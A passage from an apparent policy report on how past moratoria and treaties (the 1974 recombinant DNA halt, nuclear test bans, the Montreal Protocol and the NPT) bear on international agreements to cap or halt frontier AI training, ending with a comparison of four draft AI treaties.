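The participants replaced the halt with a set of precautions and a shorter list of prohibited experiments, including any with DNA from highly dangerous germs or with toxin genes. They had few data and had not shown that the work was safe. They meant the standards to be strict at first and to change as people learned more. According to Cobb, they also had a less noble motive, the fear of harsher rules from the federal government.

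### Guidelines that followed the money

The NIH took another sixteen months to turn the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines. Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH's director, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by 1976 the voluntary agreements were losing their influence over scientists, and some towns were threatening to regulate or ban the research themselves. He issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976 without waiting for an environmental impact statement, which could have taken years. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, later sued to stop the research.

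According to the National Institutes of Health (1976), the guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and applied to the agency's own laboratories, its grantees and its contractors. They did not have the force of law, but the NIH could stop funding anyone who broke them. In 1981 it withdrew some funding from Martin Cline, a researcher in California who had tried recombinant DNA on two patients without approval.

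The guidelines did not bind companies or anyone else working without federal money. Other federal agencies soon applied them to the research they funded, and most companies chose to comply, according to Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* claims instead that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled private laboratories to follow the guidelines. Johnson's version is more convincing because she was writing at the time and because, according to Fredrickson, the government was only beginning to explore using those agencies' powers at the end of 1978.

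Some local authorities filled part of the gap. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard and MIT agreed to stop their riskier experiments while a board of eight citizens studied the matter. In February 1977 the city council let the work resume under standards only slightly stricter than the federal ones, as Time's *Doomsday* reported.

### Why Congress passed no law

A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that only a statute could extend the guidelines to all recombinant DNA research in the country. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills in 1977 and 1978. Some would have licensed laboratories, and others would have halted all the research pending a risk assessment. Two major bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote. A 1980 bill that would only have required private laboratories to notify the government of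 their work also failed.

Scientists lobbied hard against the bills. At a conference in June 1977, 137 of them signed a letter to Congress opposing Senator Edward Kennedy's S. 1217, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Legislators also disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local rules, much as they now do over AI. The demand for a law faded as researchers found that the dangers had been overstated. The voluntary halt and the guidelines probably also gave Congress less reason to act.

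### How the guidelines were loosened

Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed revision within six months, but the revision took until January 1979. The NIH had not included a procedure for amending them or given its officials the power to make minor changes. Fredrickson also thought the scientists should have consulted more experts on infectious disease, who knew how unlikely *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, was to become an epidemic germ.

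The 1979 version of the guidelines required the NIH to publish each proposed change at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in public, after which the director would decide. The rules then loosened quickly. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the safeguards for some experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research altogether. Two committee members proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

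### Is Asilomar a good model?

Some scientists concluded that the halt had been a mistake. *An Absolute Good?* (Distillations, 2025) describes how people kept asking Berg whether he regretted speaking out. It also quotes James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but came to regret it, calling the halt "a silly emotional response". By 2004 researchers had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments, and Berg knew of no documented harm to public health. But nobody could have known this in 1974, and a seven-month halt was a small sacrifice for finding out more. The stronger complaint is that for thirty months the NIH could not easily relax rules it already knew were too strict.

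Historians object more often to what the conference left out. Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), wrote that it had focused "on the means, not the ends", because it excluded the genetic modification of people and deliberate misuse. Berg replies that those possibilities were still far off and that a three-day meeting had to deal with the immediate danger. This defence is fair for human genetics but weaker for weapons. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme that involved members of its Asilomar delegation, according to Cobb. Participants thought the new Biological Weapons Convention had dealt with that problem. But the convention provides for no inspections, and the programme stayed hidden until defectors exposed it, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies*.

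Another objection is that scientists were deciding about risks to everyone else. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that such self-regulation protects scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually produces distrust. In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy suggests the conference may have made it harder for scientists to take the public's concerns seriously. Alexander Capron, who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that the participants were mostly excited about doing the work. Berg thinks the conference gained the public's trust because the scientists raised the alarm themselves and let reporters watch. But reporters had no vote, and the lawsuits and local hearings that followed suggest that many people were not reassured. The NIH did more to answer the objection by holding public hearings and, in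 1978, adding members from outside biology to its advisory committee.

Berg himself doubts the model would work for later disputes. Everyone at Asilomar wanted the research to continue, and they finished before anyone had organised a lasting opposition. He thinks a similar conference would fail where participants have large financial interests or irreconcilable values. The anniversary meeting in 2025 supports him to some extent. Its 300 participants discussed subjects ranging from weapons to the ownership of biotechnology and produced 27 separate statements, each needing support from only a tenth of them. A narrow agenda makes agreement much easier, though it leaves out questions that may turn out to matter more.

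### The nuclear test halt of 1958 to 1961

Governments had a much harder time with nuclear tests, because each feared that its rivals would cheat. United Nations disarmament talks stalled in 1955 when the Soviet Union opposed on-site inspections, which it thought would be used for spying, according to *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* (Diallo, 2014), a student paper on treaty design. Public alarm about radioactive fallout kept the idea of a test ban alive.

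In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did. Those two countries first finished the tests they had planned, then offered to stop for a year from 31 October, the day talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November, and after that none of the three tested for almost three years.

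The three governments announced the halt separately, with no common text, no inspectors and no agreement on how it would end. After the first year, President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice before it did. France had promised nothing and tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. It set off more than fifty explosions in just over two months, including the largest in history. It must have prepared many of these during the halt. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet explosion.

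### Why governments could ban tests in the air first

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere releases radioactive debris, which the wind carries across borders. Other countries can collect the debris with aircraft and identify it. The United States detected the first Soviet bomb test this way in 1949, without entering Soviet territory.

Debris from a nuclear explosion deep underground usually stays trapped there, so the main evidence to reach other countries is a tremor. Seismometers could pick up large explosions, but in the early 1960s scientists could not reliably tell smaller ones from the many earthquakes each year. To settle a doubtful case, inspectors would have had to visit the site and look for radioactivity. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year, while the United States and Britain wanted at least seven.

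In the summer of 1963 the three governments gave up on this problem and left underground tests out of the treaty. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on the text ten days later. The talks were short because the governments had argued over the subject for years and already had a draft of a limited ban. The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Only its three original parties had to ratify it, and it entered into force on 10 October 1963, about nine weeks after they signed it.

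The treaty moved most testing underground without ending it. The three countries went on to conduct more than a thousand underground tests, which let them keep developing new weapons. France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere for years. The treaty did greatly reduce fallout, which had alarmed the public most. That seems a good result for a ban that each side could check from its own territory, but it would have been a poor one if the main aim had been to stop the arms race.

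### The treaty that needs 44 states

Governments began to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests in 1994. Diallo describes their dispute over how the treaty should enter into force. Russia, Britain and France wanted it to wait until every nuclear power, including India, Israel and Pakistan, had ratified it. The Russian ambassador warned that a treaty without the key states "may become a caricature of itself". Japan and Australia preferred to require a set number of ratifications, since naming particular states would give each of them a veto. The United States suggested that the parties might later waive the condition, but the other nuclear powers refused.

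In June 1996 the chairman, Jaap Ramaker, proposed a list of 44 states with nuclear reactors, all of which would have to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force. India objected to the treaty and blocked it in the Geneva conference, which worked by consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3 on 10 September. India could still keep the treaty from entering into force by refusing to ratify it, because it was one of the 44 states.

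The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force. India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify it, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which raised the number of states whose ratification is still needed to nine. None of the nine seems to have ratified it since.

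By the 1990s verification was no longer the main technical obstacle. The signatories have built a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017. But inspectors can't visit a suspected test site under the treaty until the treaty enters into force. The drafters wanted no important state to stay outside while others were bound, so the treaty legally binds no state to its full terms.

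### How to design a moratorium

The two halts differed in almost every feature that a moratorium needs to settle.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Nuclear tests, 1958–61 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Two kinds of experiment | All nuclear tests by three countries |
| Duration | Seven months | Planned for one year, lasted almost three |
| Condition for ending | A conference to decide on precautions | None agreed |
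| Detection of breach | No inspections | Air samples and seismometers, which could miss small underground tests |
| Work during the halt | Assessing risks and preparing safety rules | Treaty talks and research on detection, but also preparations for new tests |

A halt is easier to keep if its scope is narrow, because people can carry on with related work. At least between rivals, the scope should also depend on what each side can detect. The biologists could do without inspections because they mostly trusted each other and expected to gain little from cheating. The nuclear powers needed a way to check on each other, so they achieved a lasting ban only when they limited it to tests they could detect from abroad.

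The condition for ending a halt is harder to choose. If it ends on a fixed date, people may resume the work without having learned anything. If it ends only when someone has solved the safety problem, it may last indefinitely, and the pressure to break it will grow. The biologists avoided both problems by tying the end to a decision about precautions and continuing to forbid the most dangerous experiments. OpenAI, by contrast, decided on its own when to end its 2026 pauses.

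The work done during a halt matters at least as much as its length. The biologists used the time to prepare rules, and at Asilomar they also planned safer strains of bacteria. The Geneva negotiators had far longer but could not agree on inspections, and meanwhile the Soviet Union prepared to test again. A halt between rivals therefore needs limits on preparing to resume, or at least a long notice period, so that a country that stops in good faith does not fall behind when another resumes.

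### Dates

| Date | Recombinant DNA halt | NIH guidelines | Nuclear test halt | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First formal proposal | July 1974 | July 1974 | March 1958 | 1955 | 1993 |
| Start of drafting or talks | April 1974 | 1975 | None on a joint text | October 1958 | 1994 |
| Adoption | July 1974 | 23 June 1976 | 1958, by separate announcements | 5 August 1963 (signature) | 10 September 1996 |
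| Entry into force | July 1974; ended February 1975 | 23 June 1976 | November 1958; ended 1 September 1961 | 10 October 1963 | None |
| First day of enforceability | None | 23 June 1976, through funding | None | 10 October 1963, between the parties | None |
| First enforcement action | None | By 1981 | None | No body has the task of punishing breaches | None |

The NIH guidelines had a lead time of 23 months. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took about eight years, or just under five counting from the start of the Geneva talks. The comprehensive treaty has taken 33 years so far.

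## The ozone and nuclear non-proliferation treaties: trade bans and inspections

The comprehensive test ban still binds no state, but two other global treaties have been in force for decades and cover almost every country. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 is meant to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. People who draft AI treaties borrow inspections from the NPT, along with two features of the Montreal Protocol: a ban on trade with countries that stay out and a way to tighten limits without a new round of ratifications.

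### From a warning in 1974 to a treaty in 1989

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. This ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers had used CFCs in refrigerators and later in spray cans because they are stable. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), this stability also lets CFCs drift upwards intact until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone repeatedly without being used up.

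A few governments acted before anyone had observed damage to the ozone layer. Around the end of the 1970s the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway banned CFCs in most spray cans, where other propellants and simple pumps could replace them cheaply. The European Community only froze its capacity to make CFCs and cut their use in spray cans by 30%.

Treaty talks began in 1982 under the United Nations Environment Programme. The Americans and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban CFC spray cans, while the Europeans wanted everyone to cap production capacity, so each side was asking for a rule it already met. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, adopted on 22 March 1985, therefore set no limits on CFCs. It committed its parties to research, sharing information and further talks. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning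 sharply every spring.

Negotiators began work on a protocol with limits in December 1986 and finished it on 16 September 1987. It needed ratifications from states that accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption to enter into force, according to a treaty record on the Omani legal site Qanoon. This ensured that most of the large consumers would join, but gave no named country a veto like the one India has over the comprehensive test ban. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989.

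### Tightening the limits without ratification

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* limits each country's production and consumption of the chemicals it covers. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and weights each chemical by the damage it does. For example, a tonne of halon 1301, used in fire extinguishers, counts as ten tonnes, and a tonne of halon 1211 as three. Governments can calculate these totals with figures from a few factories and from customs, without inspecting refrigerators.

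The parties can adjust these limits in five steps:

1. Scientific and technical panels assess the evidence at least every four years.
2. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposed change to all parties six months before they meet.
3. The parties try to reach consensus.
4. If that fails, they vote. A change needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
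5. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after they receive notice.

Governments used this procedure quickly. The original text, in the legal database Lexaris, required countries to halve their CFC use from July 1998, so a country that used 100,000 tonnes in 1986 could have gone on using 50,000 tonnes a year indefinitely. After two rounds of adjustments, the limit for richer countries was 25% of the 1986 level from 1994 and zero from 1996. The Parties to the Montreal Protocol have made smaller changes in the same way. In 1995 they tightened the cap on one group of substitutes by replacing the words "three point one" with "two point eight".

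In practice the parties have settled the adjustments by consensus, but because they can vote, a country that objects alone can't hold out for a weaker text as Russia did in the talks on autonomous weapons. The procedure covers only chemicals already on the protocol's lists. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

An AI treaty would need a similar procedure, because any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which argues for the ability to halt large training runs worldwide, suggests that an expert panel should regularly revise the threshold. But the ozone procedure depended on measurements that governments trusted, such as how much ozone a tonne of halon destroys, and nobody can calculate how much danger a given amount of computation adds. The United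 States and China would also have to accept that other countries might outvote them on a technology they consider vital to their security. If the treaty instead required both to consent, each would again have a veto.

### The ban on trade with non-parties

A country outside the protocol gradually lost access to members' markets. From 1990 members could not import CFCs or halons from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export any to them. Members also agreed to ban imports of products that contained these chemicals, such as refrigerators. They considered a ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but decided it wasn't feasible.

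A meeting of the parties could exempt non-parties that kept to the limits anyway. A member that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, so it can lose its trade in that chemical if it ignores an amendment.

A country that imported CFCs and exported refrigerators would lose first its supplier and then its customers if it stayed out of the treaty, and the loss would grow with every new member. The ban also protected members' industries, because a company could not move its factory to a non-member and sell the products back. It is hard to say how much the threat achieved by itself, because members also offered poorer countries money. Every state eventually joined, leaving hardly any trade for the bans to restrict.

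The ozone treaty's trade ban depended on there being few producers, most of them in member countries, and on goods that customs officers could stop. Advanced AI chips meet both conditions, probably better than CFCs did, but the American chip controls lack the treaty's exemption for non-members that follow its rules. Models are much harder to keep out than chips because they cross borders as files or online services. Most of what a non-member produced with AI would show no trace of it, like circuit boards made using CFCs.

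### Delay and money for poorer countries

Under the ozone treaty, developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person could delay compliance by ten years, as long as they stayed below that amount. They then had until 2010 to end CFC production and use. China and India also wanted financial help before they would join, so in 1990 the parties set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching away from these chemicals. The fund had $240 million for its first three years.

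The protocol acknowledges that poorer countries' ability to comply depends on the fund and on access to technology. If a country can't comply because that help is inadequate, it can notify the other parties, who may not start proceedings against it until they have met to discuss the matter.

The ozone treaty could give developing countries a ten-year delay because they used so little of the restricted chemicals at the time. An AI treaty with a threshold near the frontier would not directly restrict most countries, since they have no company able to reach it. They would be more likely to ask for access to good models and chips than for extra time. China is the exception. It is only months behind the leaders, so a ten-year delay for it would defeat the purpose of a cap.

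### Did the treaty succeed because of the substitutes?

Substitutes made it easier for governments to ban CFCs, but companies still had to develop them. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely. It resumed the work in 1986 and announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The treaty gave companies a guaranteed market for substitutes that cost more than CFCs.

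Some substitutes, called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 requires richer countries to cut HFCs to 15% of a baseline by 2036. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports that 164 parties have ratified the amendment and expects it to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

AI has no such convenient replacement. Refrigerator buyers did not care which gas kept their food cold, but buyers of frontier models want the same general ability that makes those models dangerous. Narrow models, such as those that predict protein shapes, can replace frontier models for some purposes. A cap might push more investment into narrow models, much as the protocol pushed DuPont to invest in substitutes, but it would still take away something that customers want.

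### What the ozone treaty achieved

Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that these chemicals have fallen by about a third over Antarctica since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

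The size of the hole in any one year shows little about this trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because of unusual winds over Antarctica. The 2026 hole peaked at 10.5 million square miles. NASA's Paul Newman, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

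Atmospheric monitoring also helped to catch violations. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one type of CFC had been rising for several years, although no country admitted to making it. Researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. A secret AI training run releases nothing that a neighbouring country could measure in this way.

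The treaty's main remaining weakness is that it exempts CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that the negotiators assumed only 0.5% of these chemicals would escape. Down To Earth gives the current rate as about 3.6%, and the exempted use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. An AI treaty that exempted research or smaller training runs would depend on a similar forecast, and should probably require its parties to check it regularly.

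### The nuclear bargain

Governments first tried to agree on much stronger controls on nuclear technology. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. No country could have vetoed the punishment of an offender. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. Neither side trusted the other enough to take the first step, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

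President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal in December 1953, which led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The agency promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons. At first it inspected mainly the plants and material that countries chose to place under its supervision.

Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. The two superpowers produced drafts in 1965, states signed the final text on 1 July 1968, and it entered into force on 5 March 1970. Under the treaty, the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but promise not to help others get them and to negotiate disarmament in good faith. All other members promise to accept IAEA inspections and never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return,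 they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

Many of those members complain that the five have not kept their part of the bargain. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range nuclear weapons, and then suspended its participation. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and all three built bombs. Still, President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them now. The treaty deserves some of the credit, although American promises to defend allies such as Japan and Germany also gave those countries less reason to build their own.

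The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on this bargain because both wanted to keep other countries out. The United States and China might likewise want to keep others out of frontier AI. But a country can prosper without nuclear weapons, whereas giving up the most capable AI could put its ordinary industries at a large disadvantage, so it would ask for much more in return. The nuclear treaty also had a clear test of who counted as a nuclear power, while an AI treaty would have to distinguish between companies whose models are only months apart.

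### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The IAEA treats nuclear material much as an auditor treats money:

1. A country declares all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the designs of the plants that hold it.
2. Each plant keeps a record of what it receives and ships out.
3. Inspectors compare the records with the material. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories.
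4. They install cameras and seals, which show whether anyone has moved material between visits.
5. They calculate what is missing and ask the country to explain any significant gap.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 180. It should have 520 kilograms left. If inspectors find 517, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for.

To judge whether a gap matters, the IAEA compares it with a "significant quantity", roughly enough material to make one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the type of atom that sustains the explosion. Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. IAEA (2025)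 reminded Iran that the agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of such uranium within a month.

The method is less reliable at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the significant quantity for plutonium. Inspectors therefore also need cameras and seals at these plants.

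Inspectors could count AI chips in the same way, and more precisely, since chips come in whole numbers. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide chip register for this reason. But inspectors can test a uranium sample to learn how close it is to weapons grade, while a chip looks the same whether it has trained a dangerous model or answered customers' questions. The computation needed for a given ability also keeps falling, whereas the amount of uranium in a bomb stays roughly constant. And once someone has trained a model, they can copy it without using any more chips.

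### Iraq's hidden programme and the inspections of 1997

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they found that it had also run a large secret programme to enrich uranium, with some of the work done in other buildings on a site they had been visiting. Iraq had left the secret programme out of its accounts, so the inspectors' checks had not revealed it.

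The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model for stronger agreements. A country that accepts it must report on activities from uranium mining to waste, including some research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces to find microscopic traces of uranium, which can survive for years. But each country decides whether to accept these inspections. According to the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), the IAEA has concluded for 75 countries that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use, and is still evaluating another 63 that have accepted the stronger inspections.

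The IAEA reports that it carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 locations in 2024. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency reached a conclusion for 175 of the 190 countries where it applied safeguards. The other 15 have old agreements for countries with little nuclear material, which the IAEA says suspend its right to inspect.

Inspectors can look for signs of a nuclear programme, on the ground and by satellite, because uranium enrichment takes special equipment and large reactors are hard to hide. The data centres that train frontier models are also conspicuous, because they need enormous amounts of electricity and cooling. Secret sites are still a danger, though. An Iranian opposition group, not inspectors, first exposed Iran's hidden facilities in 2002. The IAEA later relied partly on uranium traces to conclude that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear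 programme until the early 2000s, but a deleted AI training run might leave no traces.

Inspections of AI companies would also threaten trade secrets more directly than nuclear inspections do. Someone who examines a training run may learn things a rival company would pay to know, whereas a nuclear inspector can weigh uranium without learning how to build a better reactor. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a method for verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information.

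### Suppliers

The NPT forbids its members to sell nuclear material or special equipment to a non-nuclear country unless the IAEA can inspect the material involved. India showed how weak this rule was in 1974, when it exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on stricter export lists. Since 1992 its members have generally required buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear material, including any they made themselves.

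The group's rules are not legally binding, and its members made an exception for India in 2008 although India had never joined the NPT. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea until it was exposed in the early 2000s. Supplier controls probably slowed these countries more than they stopped them. The chip controls depend on a similarly small group of suppliers, but they don't include inspections.

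### What happens after a breach

The IAEA can't punish countries itself. Its 35-member board, which reserves 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, can report a country to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto this, and they are the same five countries that the non-proliferation treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons.

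The Security Council did act on Iran at first, passing six resolutions between 2006 and 2010, which are listed in a text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). In 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors found that Iran was complying, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran then gradually stopped keeping to the limits.

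Under the 2015 deal, if a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore help restore the sanctions but not block them. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in 2025. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) treats the old resolutions as back in effect, but Russia and China dispute this.

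On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in breach of its duties. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without access it could not rule out that material had been diverted (IAEA, 2026). The board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September by 23 votes to 3, with Russia and China opposed, so new sanctions are unlikely. By November the agency still did not know the exact location of one enrichment plant, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

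Iran says inspections can't resume while the United States threatens to attack. Other governments may conclude that telling inspectors where their facilities are would help an enemy target them. An AI treaty that required countries to declare their largest data centres would raise the same concern.

### Leaving the treaty

A member may leave the NPT after three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea joined in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its declared plutonium did not match their samples, and they asked to see two more sites. North Korea refused and gave notice in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it froze its plutonium programme under a deal with the United States.

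That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty with one day's notice, saying it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. The Security Council imposed no sanctions at the time. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

The inspections had worked, since they revealed North Korea's false declaration. But North Korea could still learn about nuclear technology as a member of the treaty, keep its plants and then leave. Iran may consider leaving too. On 12 November 2026 the Assembly of Experts, which chooses the country's supreme leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). Iran remains a member.

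If a country left an AI treaty, the other members would have less time to react. A country that left with its data centres intact could begin a forbidden training run the next day and might finish it within months. A long notice period would help, but a government willing to break the treaty might ignore it. A firmer safeguard would be to prevent large stocks of chips from building up outside joint supervision.

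### Dates

| Date | Ozone convention (Vienna) | Montreal Protocol | International Atomic Energy Agency | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First formal proposal | May 1981 | 1983 (Nordic draft limits) | December 1953 | October 1958 |
| Start of drafting or talks | January 1982 | December 1986 | 1954 | 1965 |
| Adoption | 22 March 1985 | 16 September 1987 | 23 October 1956 | June 1968 |
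| Entry into force | 22 September 1988 | 1 January 1989 | 29 July 1957 | 5 March 1970 |
| First day of enforceability | 22 September 1988, between the parties | 1 July 1989, when the first limit began | 29 July 1957 | 5 March 1970 |
| First enforcement action | No body has the task of punishing breaches | 1995, against Russia and others that missed the CFC deadline | July 1991, when the board reported Iraq to the Security Council | July 1991, the same case |

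The Montreal Protocol took about six years, though the final talks took only nine months. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took eleven years and five months, or almost 24 years counting from the Baruch Plan.

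## Draft treaties to cap or halt frontier AI

Researchers have written several draft treaties to limit the most capable AI models, but no government seems to have put one forward for negotiation. The drafts are part of a longer series of public calls for a halt. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. None of the leading companies paused.

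In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The statement gave no threshold and did not explain how countries would check on each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a ban could work in practice.

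### Four drafts compared

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted an early treaty of this kind, with fourteen articles. Its members would ban AI systems trained with more computation than a set cap and regulate the larger systems below it. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) prefer a conditional treaty, under which a company could train a model of any size unless public auditors found the risk unacceptable.

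Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose stopping both large training runs and the research that makes smaller ones more powerful. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes a similar cap among the NATO countries and China and focuses on how that cap should end.

| | Miotti, November 2023 | Scholefield and colleagues, March 2025 | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Finke, July 2026 |
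|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity limited | Developing, possessing or using models above the cap; any human-level AI | Developing models that auditors find unacceptably risky | Training above the cap; research that leads towards superintelligence | Training above a cap |
| Threshold | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; regulation above 10^21 | AI safety institutes would set it | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring above 10^22 | Left open |
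| Verifier | States report their own hardware; members negotiate an agency later | AI safety institutes, accredited auditors, perhaps international inspectors | A technical body, plus American and Chinese intelligence | Not specified |
| Sanction | No set penalty; members report suspected violations to the UN Security Council | Member states must pause the model | Diplomacy and economic sanctions, then other ways to disrupt a project | Mainly loss of reputation |
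| Non-parties | No trade restrictions | Trade and shared benefits to attract them | No access to AI chips; pressure to join | Pressure to join |
| Ending or leaving | An agency may lift the cap on compelling evidence of safety; six months' notice to leave | No terms among the listed provisions | Lasts until the danger has passed, possibly decades | Five years, with a possible two more; four months' notice to leave |

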